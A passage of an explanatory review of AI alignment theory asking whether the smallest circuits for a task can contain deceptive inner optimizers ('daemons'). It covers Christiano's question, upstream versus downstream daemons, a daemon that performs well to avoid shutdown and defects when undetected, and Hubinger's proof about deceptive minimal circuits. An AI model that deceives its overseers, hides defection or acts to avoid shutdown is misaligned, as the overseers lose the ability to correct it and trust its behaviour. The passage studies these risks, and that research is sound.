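Hubinger and colleagues call this effect pre-computation. The selection process finds proxies that go along with good performance and builds them into the system, so the system doesn't have to work them out each time it runs. Their extreme example is a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pre-computation requires a fairly stable link between the proxy and the real objective, but an imperfect link can be good enough if the system uses the freed computation to plan better. They expect the pressure toward proxies to grow with the complexity of the environment,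 because there is more to work out and there are more proxies to choose from. They therefore argue that a penalty on running time may make inner optimizers less likely, but also makes those that do arise more likely to have the wrong goal. A limit on gates should have the same effects, since every derivation during a run takes gates.

Eli Tyre, another commenter, wondered whether the saving is real. Tyre noted that people pursue their own goals and do well at fitness as a side effect. They do not have one part that pursues fitness and another that waits for a chance to betray evolution, so it is unclear what one would cut away. Still, one could in principle build a mammal-like brain that did aim at spreading its genes. Tyre had no strong intuition about whether it would be smaller than a human brain, and guessed that goals account for almost none of the difference in size. Tyre also knew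 of no good reason why aiming at something else should work better than aiming at the target, and thought evolution's indirect approach seemed to come from the limits of its search.

Some explanations of human goals depend on how evolution searches. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans had no concept of genes until very recently. It is much harder to evolve a mind that represents "passing on my genes" than one that responds to injury, sex or power. Agents that pursue goals with quick feedback also have an advantage when feedback on the true objective is slow. Neither explanation applies to the smallest circuit for a task, because it is the smallest whether or not any process could find it. But a circuit with fitness as its goal would still need gates to work out on each run that it should seek food, and those gates add to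 its size.

A direct fitness maximizer could avoid most of that derivation by storing its conclusions, such as that food is good and stubbed toes are bad. It would act on these in familiar environments and reason from fitness only in strange ones. But if the support contains no strange environments and this reasoning has its own gates, then by the deletion argument the smallest circuit would omit that reasoning and keep only the stored subgoals.

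Tyre's guess about size doesn't make the direct maximizer the smallest circuit, because a difference of one gate is enough to decide which circuit is smallest. The guess matters more for a realistic penalty on size, because a mild penalty will hardly favor either brain if the two differ by a tiny fraction of their total size.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

Christiano agreed with Dai's basic point and called it important. He then separated two concerns that his post had treated as one. Let X be the result that the selection process rewards. An upstream daemon optimizes something that leads to X on the training inputs, as eating leads to survival and children. A downstream daemon optimizes something that X leads to, and reasons backward from that goal to X. For example, its goal may be to stay in use, so it predicts well because good predictors stay in use.

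He wrote that the arguments in his post plausibly apply only to downstream daemons, which have to reason from their own goal to X. An upstream daemon has no such reasoning to delete. The circuit that seeks sweetness does no reasoning about nourishment, and adding it would take 4,000 more gates.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction with two cleaning robots. The first wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Its sweeping cleans the floor, so it scores well in training, but given the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. They call this side-effect alignment, and it corresponds to an upstream daemon. The second robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to get some. If it found an easier source, such as the soil in a potted plant, it would vacuum that instead. They call this instrumental alignment, and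 it corresponds to a downstream daemon, which produces the rewarded result as a means to something else.

This robot does not model the selection process or deceive anyone. Christiano's definition covers it, although discussions of downstream daemons usually concern the narrower case in which performing well helps the daemon achieve its goal by getting it selected. The deletion argument works in both cases. If vacuuming the floor is always the best way to collect dust in training, a smaller circuit can have "vacuum the floor" built in and leave out the goal of collecting dust.

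Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the same division in a thought experiment. Suppose human technology stayed at its present level and evolution kept selecting among humans for far longer. It might produce people who value genetic fitness itself, people who value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, or people with other long-term goals who pursue fitness to gain power for their values. In Christiano's terms, the people who want as many children as possible are upstream daemons, and those who pursue fitness to gain power are downstream ones. To bring the analogy closer to machine learning, Carlsmith suggests imagining that evolution selects whole brains that already have all the relevant concepts, instead of genomes that build brains.

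If evolution also selected for the fewest gates, the parents would probably win, because counting children is simpler than tracing genes through nieces and cousins. The power-seekers would have to do everything the lovers of fitness do and also work out why they should do it.

Christiano warned that real cases could be complicated mixtures, and he was not sure a clean distinction was possible. One commenter doubted that the distinction was useful, and described a daemon that misbehaves within the training distribution. Suppose the best system without a daemon is right 97% of the time, and a daemon could be right 99% of the time. The daemon could be right only 98% of the time, still beat that system, and use the 1% of inputs it gave up for its own purposes. Another commenter expected a downstream daemon to be right 99% of the time until it saw a chance to act openly. The first commenter replied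 that employees often exploit this kind of slack, though competition among several daemons might remove it.

Christiano's definition of a task leaves slack because it ignores reward above the required level. If the task requires 98% accuracy, the smallest circuit may be wrong on 2% of inputs, and the definition doesn't require those errors to be harmless. But a daemon that chooses its errors needs extra gates to do so. A circuit that errs wherever that saves the most gates doesn't need those extra gates, so the slack alone gives no reason to expect a daemon.

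### Which kind is easier to deal with?

Christiano had usually thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones, but also much easier to deal with. The natural remedy is to test the system in a broad range of situations similar to the ones that matter, which has a realistic chance of revealing a goal that helps people in training but harms them when circumstances change slightly. He also had an intuition that a system disposed to accept correction would tend to stay that way, and he imagined retraining it so regularly that it never faced a very large change. A downstream daemon, by contrast, looks for the first opportunity to defect without being noticed. Its own growing ability to seize control is the change that triggers it, and that change is very hard to avoid.

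Dai had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that studies AI risk, worried more about upstream daemons. Christiano answered that people there and elsewhere usually describe daemons that start upstream and become downstream as they improve. If the daemons stayed upstream, he found it hard to be so pessimistic about testing in more situations.

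Other commenters disagreed about what this second step involves. In one account, the daemon's goal Y never changes. Pursuing Y at first brings rapid progress on X, but the two diverge under harder optimization. In another account, the daemon notices while running that the selection process selects for X, infers that it will be shut down if Y is discovered, and starts pursuing X to survive. The commenter who proposed this thought it might explain how a downstream daemon learns what X is. This account fits a system that keeps running and learning during selection. A minimal circuit would have to repeat the whole inference on every run, so the deletion argument would apply again.

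Dai also gave a reason for pessimism that doesn't require a second step. If a system fails the wider tests, its developers may not know what to do next, and a less cautious project may overtake them while they work it out. Another commenter asked why an upstream daemon should have a fairly benign goal. The definition doesn't require it to. Sweetness is a harmless goal, but many goals could lead to good performance in training, and some of them would be dangerous in a capable system.

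Under Christiano's plan for constant retraining, people would train the first system, which would then help train its successor for the next period, and so on. Dai objected that each system would have to predict the next period's inputs well enough to generate training data for them, which seems hard in a world that contains other agents, some of them hostile. Christiano answered that a system that behaves well in training but malignly on some new input must be able to tell that input apart from the training inputs. Unpredictable inputs are therefore a problem only when they are easy to recognise but hard to produce. He gave the example of a model that kills everyone when it receives an edict signed by the pope. Testers can't forge the signature, but they might find the part of the model that checks it and see what happens when the check passes.

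Dai pointed out that the remedies now depended on one another. If testers could guarantee good behaviour on every possible input, constant retraining would be unnecessary. If they could guarantee it only on some inputs, the system would still have to predict which inputs were coming.

The pope's signature is also a poor example of the daemons Dai described. A minimal circuit has no separate check that never passes on the support, and the circuit that seeks sweetness has no check at all. It handles artificial sweetener with the same gates it uses for honey, so testers would find no trigger inside it. To find the problem, they would have to understand what the circuit is comparing. Christiano did not expect to prevent every such failure, but he hoped to prevent those in which a subgoal leads the system to take power away from people, which he thought a real catastrophe would require.

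### Predicting an opponent

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a counterexample in which a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. If the opponent plans, the circuit may have to reproduce that planning, and it then contains an adversary. One could object that the task itself requires an adversary, so Kosoy further assumed that later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. In the training games, the opponent chooses a strategy whose best response is as exploitable as possible.

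Write b(s) for the player's best response to a strategy s, and u(t, b(s)) for the opponent's payoff from playing t against that response. In training, the opponent plays the s that maximizes

max over t of u(t, b(s)).

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could play rock until the player learns to answer with paper, then switch to scissors when the games that matter begin. This version is too simple to put an agent in the circuit, because "the opponent plays rock" is a fixed output that takes no gates. The example needs games whose rules vary from one input to the next, so that the opponent has to look for a new bait each time and the circuit has to find the same one.

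When the training games are varied, it is hard to say what could be cut from the circuit. The search for the bait is the hostile part, but it also produces the correct predictions. To judge how good a bait is, the search has to work out how badly the opponent could later punish anyone who takes it. The circuit therefore computes the second half of the trap in order to predict the first half. It uses those gates in every training game, so they are not idle and the deletion argument does not apply to them.

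Kosoy says the daemon inside the circuit deceives the player once the games change. But the circuit may just keep predicting bait while the real opponent plays something else, and the player would still lose. In that case, the opponent planned the deception and the circuit only makes a wrong prediction.

Demski later suggested that a minimal circuit might not search at all, but store something closer to the compressed results of the opponent's search and follow the same policy. He thought this would be just as concerning. Kosoy replied that a circuit can also simulate the opponent's computation step by step, which may take far fewer gates than storing its results. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* uses "mesaoptimizer" (inner optimizer) only for models that search explicitly, and "consequentialist" for the wider class of models that accomplish goals in the world, with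 or without a search. Its author had been unsure whether a language model that simulates an agent counts as an inner optimizer. In these terms, Demski's version of Kosoy's circuit would be a consequentialist but not an inner optimizer.

### A predictor with time to spare

The commenter jimrandomh took up Christiano's example of a circuit that predicts what he will say. Given a question and a number n, where n is at most k, the circuit must predict Christiano's answer after n steps of thought. An obvious design chains k copies of a circuit that simulates one step, and adds a selector that reads the output of the nth copy. A smaller design leaves out the selector and always reads the last copy. This works if Christiano commits to never using extra time to change his answer to a question that could come up in training. On any question he recognises as coming from outside training, the simulated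 Christiano could use the extra steps to pursue a plan of his own.

Another commenter found the flaw, which is that a single copy predicts just as well if the answer after k steps always equals the answer after one step. Suppose each copy takes a million gates and k is 10. Leaving out the selector reduces the circuit to ten million gates, but also leaving out nine of the copies reduces it to one million and removes all the spare time.

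A small change repairs the example. Suppose hard questions need all ten steps and easy questions need only one. The circuit then has to keep the whole chain, because every copy is needed on some inputs. On easy questions, the last nine copies pass along the answer that the first one reached. This fits jimrandomh's general condition, which is that the task sometimes requires simulating an agent, and the agent can choose to pass its input through unchanged when it has nothing to add. On an easy question from outside training, the simulated Christiano has nine spare steps that he could use for his own purposes.

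Someone in the thread asked whether a smaller circuit could leave out the part of Christiano that recognises training questions. It could if that part has its own gates, but jimrandomh doubted that one could separate it if the simulated person is a neural network. The same connections would contribute to other thoughts, and on training inputs their contribution to recognising the questions would look like noise. The example therefore depends on shared gates, as the single XOR gate did. It adds a natural reason for a small circuit to give a simulated agent time that the question doesn't need.

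It also depends on the cooperation of the person the circuit predicts. If Christiano did change his mind when given more time, the design without a selector would make mistakes in training and might fail to reach the required level. Kosoy's opponent likewise has to arrange the training games in advance. Both examples show what can happen when whoever produces the data wants a particular kind of circuit to win, but they don't show that ordinary data would have the same effect.

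### People in a cheap room

A commenter called interstice described a case that needs no such preparation. The task is to predict what happens in a room full of people. The most efficient circuit will devote most of its computation to the people, who are hard to predict, and little to the chairs and desks. The simulated people might then notice flaws in the furniture and conclude that they are in a simulation. If they cared about the outside world, they could behave normally except when they thought somebody would use the prediction for an important decision.

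The people in the real room see real chairs, so a simulated person who reacts to a badly rendered chair makes the prediction worse. On inputs in the support, the smallest circuit can produce such reactions only as far as the required level of reward allows. If it needs the accuracy, it must either render the scenery well enough that nobody reacts or leave out whatever would make them react. Removing a separate component for detecting simulations would be an easy way to make the circuit smaller. But real people notice odd things, such as a wobbling table or a colleague who looks ill, and the circuit must reproduce this ability in order to predict them. A simulated person could use the same gates to notice a badly rendered chair. As in the repaired version of jimrandomh's example, the dangerous ability overlaps with one that the task requires.

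Still, interstice's example differs from Kosoy's and jimrandomh's in that saving gates itself produces the evidence that could turn the simulated people against the user. A larger circuit could include better furniture, which would give them less to notice. Christiano later asked whether the search for small circuits ever causes deception itself, or is always an "innocent bystander" to a problem with some other cause. The opponent causes the problem in Kosoy's game, but the search for a small circuit at least contributes to it in interstice's crowded room.

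### A circuit that runs any program

The commenter Ofer gave a deliberately extreme example. A circuit receives a string of 10^100 symbols that encodes a Turing machine, and it must output the machine's first 10^100 configurations. A configuration is a full record of the machine's state and memory at one step. One possible input encodes a machine that simulates a consequentialist, such as a digital copy of a human mind. On that input, the smallest circuit for the task also simulates a consequentialist.

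Nobody could build this circuit, but it exists as a mathematical object, and the example is correct. Nothing in the circuit can be deleted, because the task requires a complete record of whatever the consequentialist thinks. But the example is limited, because the consequentialist is in the input, and the circuit contains it only as a computer contains a program that a user has loaded. And if the circuit must be correct on every string of that length, no input lies outside the support, so there is no input on which it could defect. The simulated mind might influence a person who read the output, but the record would still be exactly what the task required.

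### What the restriction to generic problems gives up

Ofer presented this example to support a point Christiano had already made. In reply to an early attempt to define "contains daemons", Christiano wrote that a theorem would probably have to assume a "generic" problem, which would rule out problems with consequentialism embedded in them. Otherwise, Christiano wrote, one would have to be careful about what "daemon" means. Ofer's circuit shows that some such assumption is necessary, because without it the claim that minimal circuits contain no consequentialists is false.

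Kosoy's opponent, the simulated Christiano and the people in the room are all embedded in their tasks, so the restriction excludes those examples too. A serious drawback is that it even rules out the example in *Open question*, a circuit that predicts Christiano's behaviour, because a person is about as clear a case of embedded consequentialism as there is.

It also excludes much of what developers ask AI systems to do. They train language models to predict text that people wrote with purposes in mind. A system that negotiates, tutors or forecasts an election has to anticipate what people will do, and one that plays a game has to anticipate its opponent. A theorem about generic problems might cover finding the next prime, but it wouldn't apply directly to any of these tasks.

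Tasks of this kind also make a penalty on size less effective. A participant in a later discussion of AI systems that imitate people argued that an inner optimizer would probably add little to the complexity of emulating a brain, so only an extreme penalty could rule it out. Strict minimality is an extreme penalty, because it rejects a circuit for one unnecessary gate. But if predicting a person takes 10^15 gates and an inner optimizer adds a million, the circuit grows by only one part in a billion. A training process that favors small models only approximately would only weakly select against it.

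Christiano's other option was to define "daemon" more carefully. The term might cover only agents that the task doesn't call for, which would allow a faithful model of Christiano but not an unneeded scheming agent. However, a task specifies an agent's behavior only on the support. A simulated Christiano who is honest everywhere and one who turns treacherous outside training give the same answers on the support, so the task doesn't call for one over the other. To decide which part of the simulated person the task doesn't call for, we would have to separate the computation needed for the predictions from the rest, which can be impossible if the two share gates.

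Neither option answers Dai's argument. Human evolution may not count as a generic problem, since much of reproductive success depends on other people. But choosing among the eight dishes requires no model of an agent, and the smallest circuit still pursues sweetness, because that goal takes fewer gates than the one its designers intended.

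## If the smallest circuit learns as it runs, is what it learns safe?

Some tasks change so much from one input to the next that a circuit has to learn during the run. One input might contain a few hundred labelled photographs of birds and one unlabelled photograph, and the circuit must name the bird in the unlabelled one. The next input might contain X-rays. This task doesn't require simulating a person, and nobody has designed the data to trap the circuit. To classify each new kind of picture, the circuit may search through possible classifiers for one that fits the labels. Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit may find an unsafe classifier.

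### The two premises

Hubinger's argument is about policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation. A classifier is a policy, and so is a circuit that reads a description of a situation and outputs an action. Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score first searches for a good policy and then runs it. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. From this he derives that there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. He uses "deceptive" in his wide sense, so the policy need not be planning anything.

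Hubinger supports the first premise by pointing out that people use machine learning to solve problems like the one with the birds, so the smallest circuit may well use some form of it too. This assumes that learning takes fewer gates than storing the answers, which Rohin Shah disputed. For the second premise, Hubinger argues that if the way to learn that takes the fewest gates is to search for short programs that fit the data, and the shortest ones tend to be deceptive, as Christiano believed of Solomonoff induction, then the search will probably find a deceptive program on some task.

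The second premise has to hold for the policy that this particular smallest circuit finds. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises the premise as the existence of a task on which the model may become deceptive "under some solution". That is too weak, because almost every task has some deceptive solution, even if only a large and wasteful one. The task must also not require deception, because the conjecture in the same survey already makes an exception for tasks that do.

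### Joining several tasks into one

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over several steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving to each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. The circuit reads the current state and outputs an action, the process moves to a new state, and the circuit runs again. The value of a policy π, written V(π), is its expected total reward. If the process always ends after one action, V(π) is the expected reward in Christiano's definition of a task.

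Call the tasks T₁ to Tₙ, and write Vᵢ(π) for the value of π on task Tᵢ. Let L be the smallest circuit whose average value reaches a level B:

(V₁(L) + … + Vₙ(L)) / n ≥ B.

Hubinger builds a single process out of all n tasks, as follows.

| Part | In task Tᵢ | In the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| States | Xᵢ | The disjoint union of X₁ to Xₙ: every state of every task, with the tasks kept apart |
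| Actions | Aᵢ | In a state from Tᵢ, the actions in Aᵢ |
| Starting distribution | pᵢ(x) | pᵢ(x)/n for a state x from Tᵢ |
| Transitions | Pᵢ(x′ given x and a) | The same within a task, and 0 between tasks |
| Reward | rᵢ(a given x) | The same |

The required level is again B. In effect, chance picks one of the n tasks and then picks a starting state as that task would. Everything after that happens as in the chosen task, because no action leads from one task to another. The value of any policy π on the combined task is therefore

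V(π) = Σᵢ (1/n) Σₓ pᵢ(x) Vᵢ(π | x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π | x) is the reward that π can expect in task Tᵢ after starting from x. The last expression is the average that L had to bring up to B. So a circuit reaches B on the combined task exactly when it reaches an average of B on the separate tasks. The same circuits qualify in both cases, and the smallest of them is L in both cases. If several circuits tie for smallest, the same ones tie.

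Hubinger represents deception as a test that takes a policy and a state and returns true or false. A policy is deceptive on a process if the test returns true in at least one of the process's states. By the second premise, L is deceptive in some state of the bad task. That state also belongs to the combined task, so the smallest circuit for the combined task, which is L, is deceptive.

As a small example of the construction, suppose there are three tasks, each with a hidden rule for labelling pairs of bits. The input gives the labels of the pairs 10 and 01, followed by a new pair that is equally likely to be any of the four possible pairs. The circuit earns 1 if it labels the new pair correctly and 0 otherwise, and then the process ends.

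| Task | Hidden rule | Label of 10 | Label of 01 | Smallest circuit for this task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | The first bit | 1 | 0 | A wire from the first bit |
| T₂ | The second bit | 0 | 1 | A wire from the second bit |
| T₃ | 1 if the bits differ | 1 | 1 | One XOR gate |

For a perfect score on a single task, the circuit needs at most one gate and can ignore the given labels, which never change. The combined task has 3 × 4 = 12 possible inputs, each with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Call the given labels a and b, and the new pair q1 and q2. The circuit

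(a AND q1) XOR (b AND q2)

is right on all twelve inputs. Its three gates are the minimum for a perfect score, because all four input bits matter and it takes at least three two-input gates to join four bits into one output.

This circuit learns only in a very modest sense: it works out the rule from the examples and applies it to the new pair. It is far too small to search for anything or deceive anyone. But the smallest circuit for each task alone has the rule built in, while combining the tasks changes it to one that works out the rule on every run. Hubinger's argument depends on the same change at a much larger scale. Even if the smallest circuit that doesn't learn is safe, a circuit that learns may find an unsafe policy.

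The example also shows that the proof works only if the inputs to L already identify the task they come from, a condition Hubinger leaves implicit. Suppose the circuit received only q1 and q2. The three tasks would then be indistinguishable, and no circuit could average more than 0.75, which a single OR gate achieves. But the combined process keeps the states of different tasks separate, so each state would need a label for its task, and a circuit that received the label could score 1. The smallest circuits with and without the label would therefore differ. The condition is mild for learning problems, because the training data are part of the input.

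### A small search can return a slow policy

The combined task would pose no special danger if a small circuit could find only small, fast policies. Hubinger's main idea is that searching for the fastest algorithm isn't the fastest way to find one that works. Similarly, a programmer in a hurry settles for the first program that works, which is often slow.

Suppose two kinds of program can fit the training examples in an input. One kind is 20 bits long and takes a million gates to run, and the other is 60 bits long and takes a thousand gates. The right program differs from input to input, so the circuit has to test candidates as it runs. Testing every 20-bit program takes about 2^20 × 10^6, or 10^12, gates, while testing every 60-bit program takes about 2^60 × 10^3, or 10^21. The circuit that finds the slow program is therefore about a billion times smaller than the one that finds the fast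 program. Running the slow program once more on the unlabelled example adds only a millionth to the circuit's size, so finding a faster one would save very little.

Trying every program is a crude way to search, but Hubinger expects better methods to have a similar bias. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he writes that a fast search favours the most "reachable" algorithms, and that these are probably simple, because an algorithm that is easy to specify is usually easy to find. The 2019 post argues separately that if real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, a fast training procedure has to select partly for simplicity to do well on them. On either argument, the search inside the circuit favours short programs, which is the preference Christiano originally worried about.

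The deletion argument doesn't help much here. If the policy the search finds includes a check for whether it is being tested, that check has no gates of its own. It is part of a program the circuit generates as it runs, and the gates that execute it will execute something else on the next input. Jermyn's interpreter, in which no single gate always outputs "no", had the same feature. The circuit would need a search that recognises and avoids such policies, which would probably take *more* gates, whereas in Christiano's original argument the honest circuit was the smaller one.

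Still, programs in Solomonoff induction can run without limit, while a policy inside a circuit has to run within a limited number of gates, which the search must set aside for each candidate it tests. In the example above, a policy that needs ten million gates instead of one million makes the whole search ten times larger. So the search favours policies that are both short and reasonably fast, and a policy that reasons at length about its situation may not fit. Hubinger's second premise is therefore less secure than the claim about Solomonoff induction he models it on. It could still be true, since a candidate that already has a million gates to classify pictures may need few more to reason about being tested.

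Hubinger has also questioned whether the problem is specific to speed. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he notes that under a simplicity prior, the simplest search algorithm need not use the same measure of simplicity as the process that selected it. More generally, a search inside a model may not share the preference used to select that model.

### What the proof leaves to its premises

A commenter under the post pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. Each step would still follow if the test checked for anything else, such as whether the policy outputs 0 in a given state. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that L searches for a policy. It needs only that L is the smallest circuit to reach the average and that it passes the test somewhere.

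The commenter therefore restated the result without mentioning search. If some set of tasks has a smallest circuit that is deceptive on at least one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. So the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent without solving either.

Hubinger agreed that the result is more general and thought the generalization worth exploring. He defended the discussion of search, saying it makes the premises plausible. The proof needs a circuit L and a bad task to exist, and the discussion of learning explains why they might. He would be much less confident that the assumptions hold for other properties.

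The equivalence is hardly surprising under Christiano's definition, because he allowed any distribution over inputs, so a single task could always mix birds, X-rays and anything else. The construction makes explicit that his conjecture covers circuits that have to learn, and that any proof must account for them.

Yonadav Shavit wrote in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* that he did not "fully buy the proof". The algebra is correct once the inputs distinguish the tasks, so any remaining doubt has to be about the premises or the meaning of "deceptive". The formal definition of "deceptive" does have a gap. Hubinger's test treats a policy as a function from states to actions, so it must give the same result for any two circuits that behave identically. It therefore can't detect an inner optimizer, which is defined by its internal structure, or deception in the narrow sense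 of performing well *in order to* be selected, which is defined the same way. The proof works for any test, so the gap is easy to close by making the test depend on the gates as well as the behaviour, but it is much harder to specify what the test should detect.

### What an average allows

L has to reach the level B only on average. If values lie between 0 and 1 and L is perfect on all the other tasks, its value on one task can be as low as

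1 − n(1 − B).

With a hundred tasks and a required average of 0.99, this comes to zero, so L could fail one task completely.

The three small tasks show the effect with actual circuits.

| Circuit | Gates | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND q1) XOR (b AND q2) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a AND q1) XOR q2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| (a AND q1) OR q2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
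| q1 OR q2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the required average is 0.8, two gates are enough and one is not, so both two-gate circuits are minimal. The one with the XOR gate makes no errors on T₂ and T₃ but does no better than chance on T₁. The one with the OR gate makes the same number of errors, spread over two tasks, so the required average gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

However, requiring a high average reward limits how often a learned policy can turn against the circuit that found it. In the task with the birds, the search picks a classifier that fits the labelled photographs, and the circuit then uses it on the unlabelled one. A classifier that behaved well only until the search picked it would defect immediately, on the unlabelled photograph, and the circuit's reward depends on that answer. If the search often found such classifiers, the circuit would fall below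 the required average and be ruled out, however small it was. The bad task can therefore exist only if such failures are rare enough that the circuit still reaches the required average, if the reward doesn't penalise the harm, or if the policy answers well on every input in the support and defects only elsewhere.

Rare failures within the support are plausible because they come from a search that the circuit needs anyway, whereas a daemon that chose its own errors would need extra gates to choose them. The failures also occur during testing, so developers who checked the score on each task separately could notice them and then require a minimum score on every task. Hubinger's combined process can't include that requirement, because a policy's value in it is a single average.

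If the policy defects only outside the support, the test for deception has to cover states there. Hubinger's definition allows this, because the test only has to return true in some state, even one that never occurs. The combined process keeps those states and gives them zero probability. But it is hard to say why the learned policy would defect only in those states. A policy that is deceptive in the narrow sense has to behave well during the circuit's search and then during the tests on the circuit itself. It would need some way to recognise inputs that don't count toward selection, even though the search chose it using only the examples in one input. A policy with the wrong goal doesn't need to recognise those inputs. It can do well on the support because its goal agrees with the intended one there, like the maze-solver that heads for the green arrow. So the argument seems stronger for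 Hubinger's wide sense of "deceptive" than for the narrow one.

### Whose objective is it?

Hubinger says that the smallest circuit in his argument is "sort of trying to do the right thing". It searches for a policy that solves the problem and runs the one it finds, but on some input the easiest policy to find may be deceptive. He still considers the circuit unsafe, because its outputs on that input systematically serve values that nobody wanted.

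If the smallest circuit learns as it runs, it is harder to say whether it contains an optimizer with its own objective. The part that searches for policies is an optimizer, and its objective is to fit the examples, which is what its designers would want. The policy it finds may be another optimizer, with an objective nobody intended. But that policy exists only as a pattern of values on the wires during one run, not as a fixed part of the circuit, and the next input may produce a completely different one.

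*Risks from Learned Optimization* divides its subject into two questions, when a learned algorithm will be an optimizer and what its objective will then be. Hubinger's circuit is an optimizer with an acceptable objective, but it could still cause harm through the way it searches. In a footnote to the 2019 post, he writes that the learned search process might itself pose a problem, in addition to the learned objective.

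Whether such a circuit "contains" the harmful policy depends partly on what "contains" means, but a person who acts on the output is harmed regardless of the definition. Ofer's circuit, which runs any Turing machine it receives, contains a consequentialist only when someone supplies one. In Hubinger's case, the input contains only data, and the circuit constructs the policy itself. It is therefore more natural to attribute the harm to the circuit, although inspecting its gates would not reveal a harmful part.

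The choice of words affects which version of Christiano's question the argument answers. If the question is whether a minimal circuit can contain any search, the first premise is enough for a yes, and the bad task is unnecessary. If it is whether an unintended goal can control what a minimal circuit does, both premises are needed. If it is whether a minimal circuit can perform well just to get selected, the argument gives at most an indirect answer. The learned policy may perform well to get selected by the circuit's own search, but that motive has nothing to do with the process that selected the circuit. Christiano's intuition that the smallest circuit wastes no gates on deciding whether to cooperate could be correct about the circuit and wrong about the policies it finds. He nevertheless came to find the argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question.

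Hubinger attributes the problem to how the circuit is selected. Selecting for the fewest gates does not favor circuits that look for policies with few gates. He left open whether selecting on some other measure would favor circuits that look for policies that do well on that same measure, and he and others have since looked for one that would.

### Learning that nobody asked for

A task that gives the circuit labelled examples calls for learning. Hubinger argued that any sufficiently diverse environment could do the same, citing *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a 2019 review by Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind. The review covers memory-based meta-learning, in which developers train a system on many related tasks so that it can use its memory to adapt to a new one without further training.

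Suppose, for example, that a coin comes up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. Before the first toss, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5. After one head, the coin is of the 80% kind with probability 0.8, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads it is about 0.76. A system trained to predict tosses in many such sequences, with a new coin each time, gets the best score by making these updates, which follow from Bayes' rule and how common each kind of coin is.

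Trained systems do come close to this ideal. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The two kinds of agent also had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

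In that kind of training, developers deliberately supply many different coins. Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can arise "spontaneously", when all the data come from a single source and the system's capacity is limited. A system with limited memory that reads a very long sequence must return to the same memory state again and again. The data that follow differ each time, because the source has changed in ways the memory doesn't record. For the system, each return is like the start of a new sequence from a new source. For example, a single machine might toss an 80% coin for a thousand turns, then a 20% coin for the next thousand, and so on. A system that remembers only the last twenty tosses does best by working out from them which coin is in use. A circuit that receives the last twenty tosses as its input is in the same position.

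Ortega and colleagues warn that "we cannot easily control" what a system learns to learn in this way, and that undesirable properties could emerge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute read this as an independent discovery of inner optimizers, and wrote in its *August 2019 Newsletter* that the review discusses mesa-optimization under the heading "spontaneous meta-learning". Hubinger also treats the two terms as synonyms in his post.

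One reader found this confusing. They understood the review to show that training on one source can be equivalent to training on several, and saw no discussion in it of whether the trained model itself carries out a search. Hubinger agreed that the review's proof shows only the equivalence, but he took its broader point to be that a model can learn a learning algorithm without being set a learning task. He argued that a learning algorithm is a kind of search or optimization algorithm, so models can also learn optimization algorithms that nobody intended.

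The coins are a problem for that last step. To predict the next toss, a system needs only the number of heads and tosses so far and a formula that turns them into a probability. It learns in the ordinary sense, since its predictions improve with experience. But it isn't an optimizer under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because it doesn't try out policies or compare plans and has no explicit objective for scoring them. Spontaneous meta-learning is good evidence that a small circuit may have to learn during its run, even on data that nobody designed for the purpose. Hubinger's first premise also requires the circuit to learn by searching through policies that could have goals of their own. Counting heads takes far fewer gates than such a search, so the smallest circuit will use a method like counting wherever it is good enough.

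## When does searching take fewer gates than storing answers?

Hubinger's argument needs at least one set of tasks for which the smallest circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. A circuit with the answers built in wouldn't need the gates used for searching, so the premise holds only where storing the answers, or computing them more directly, would take more gates than searching.

### Hardcoding the policy

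In a comment on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Rohin Shah asked why the fastest solution wouldn't "just directly hardcode the policy". People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but if they had one, running it would be faster than learning it first. The argument that a minimal circuit wouldn't be deceptive should therefore also imply that it wouldn't learn, because it could store the result of the search instead. If there are several tasks, the circuit can identify the task and then run the stored policy for it.

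Hubinger expected the smallest circuit to look like a table at first. In a footnote, he argued that a learning algorithm must eventually take fewer gates, because it handles each new problem with the same machinery, while a table needs a new entry for each one. A larger table hardly slows a program down, but every entry adds gates to a circuit.

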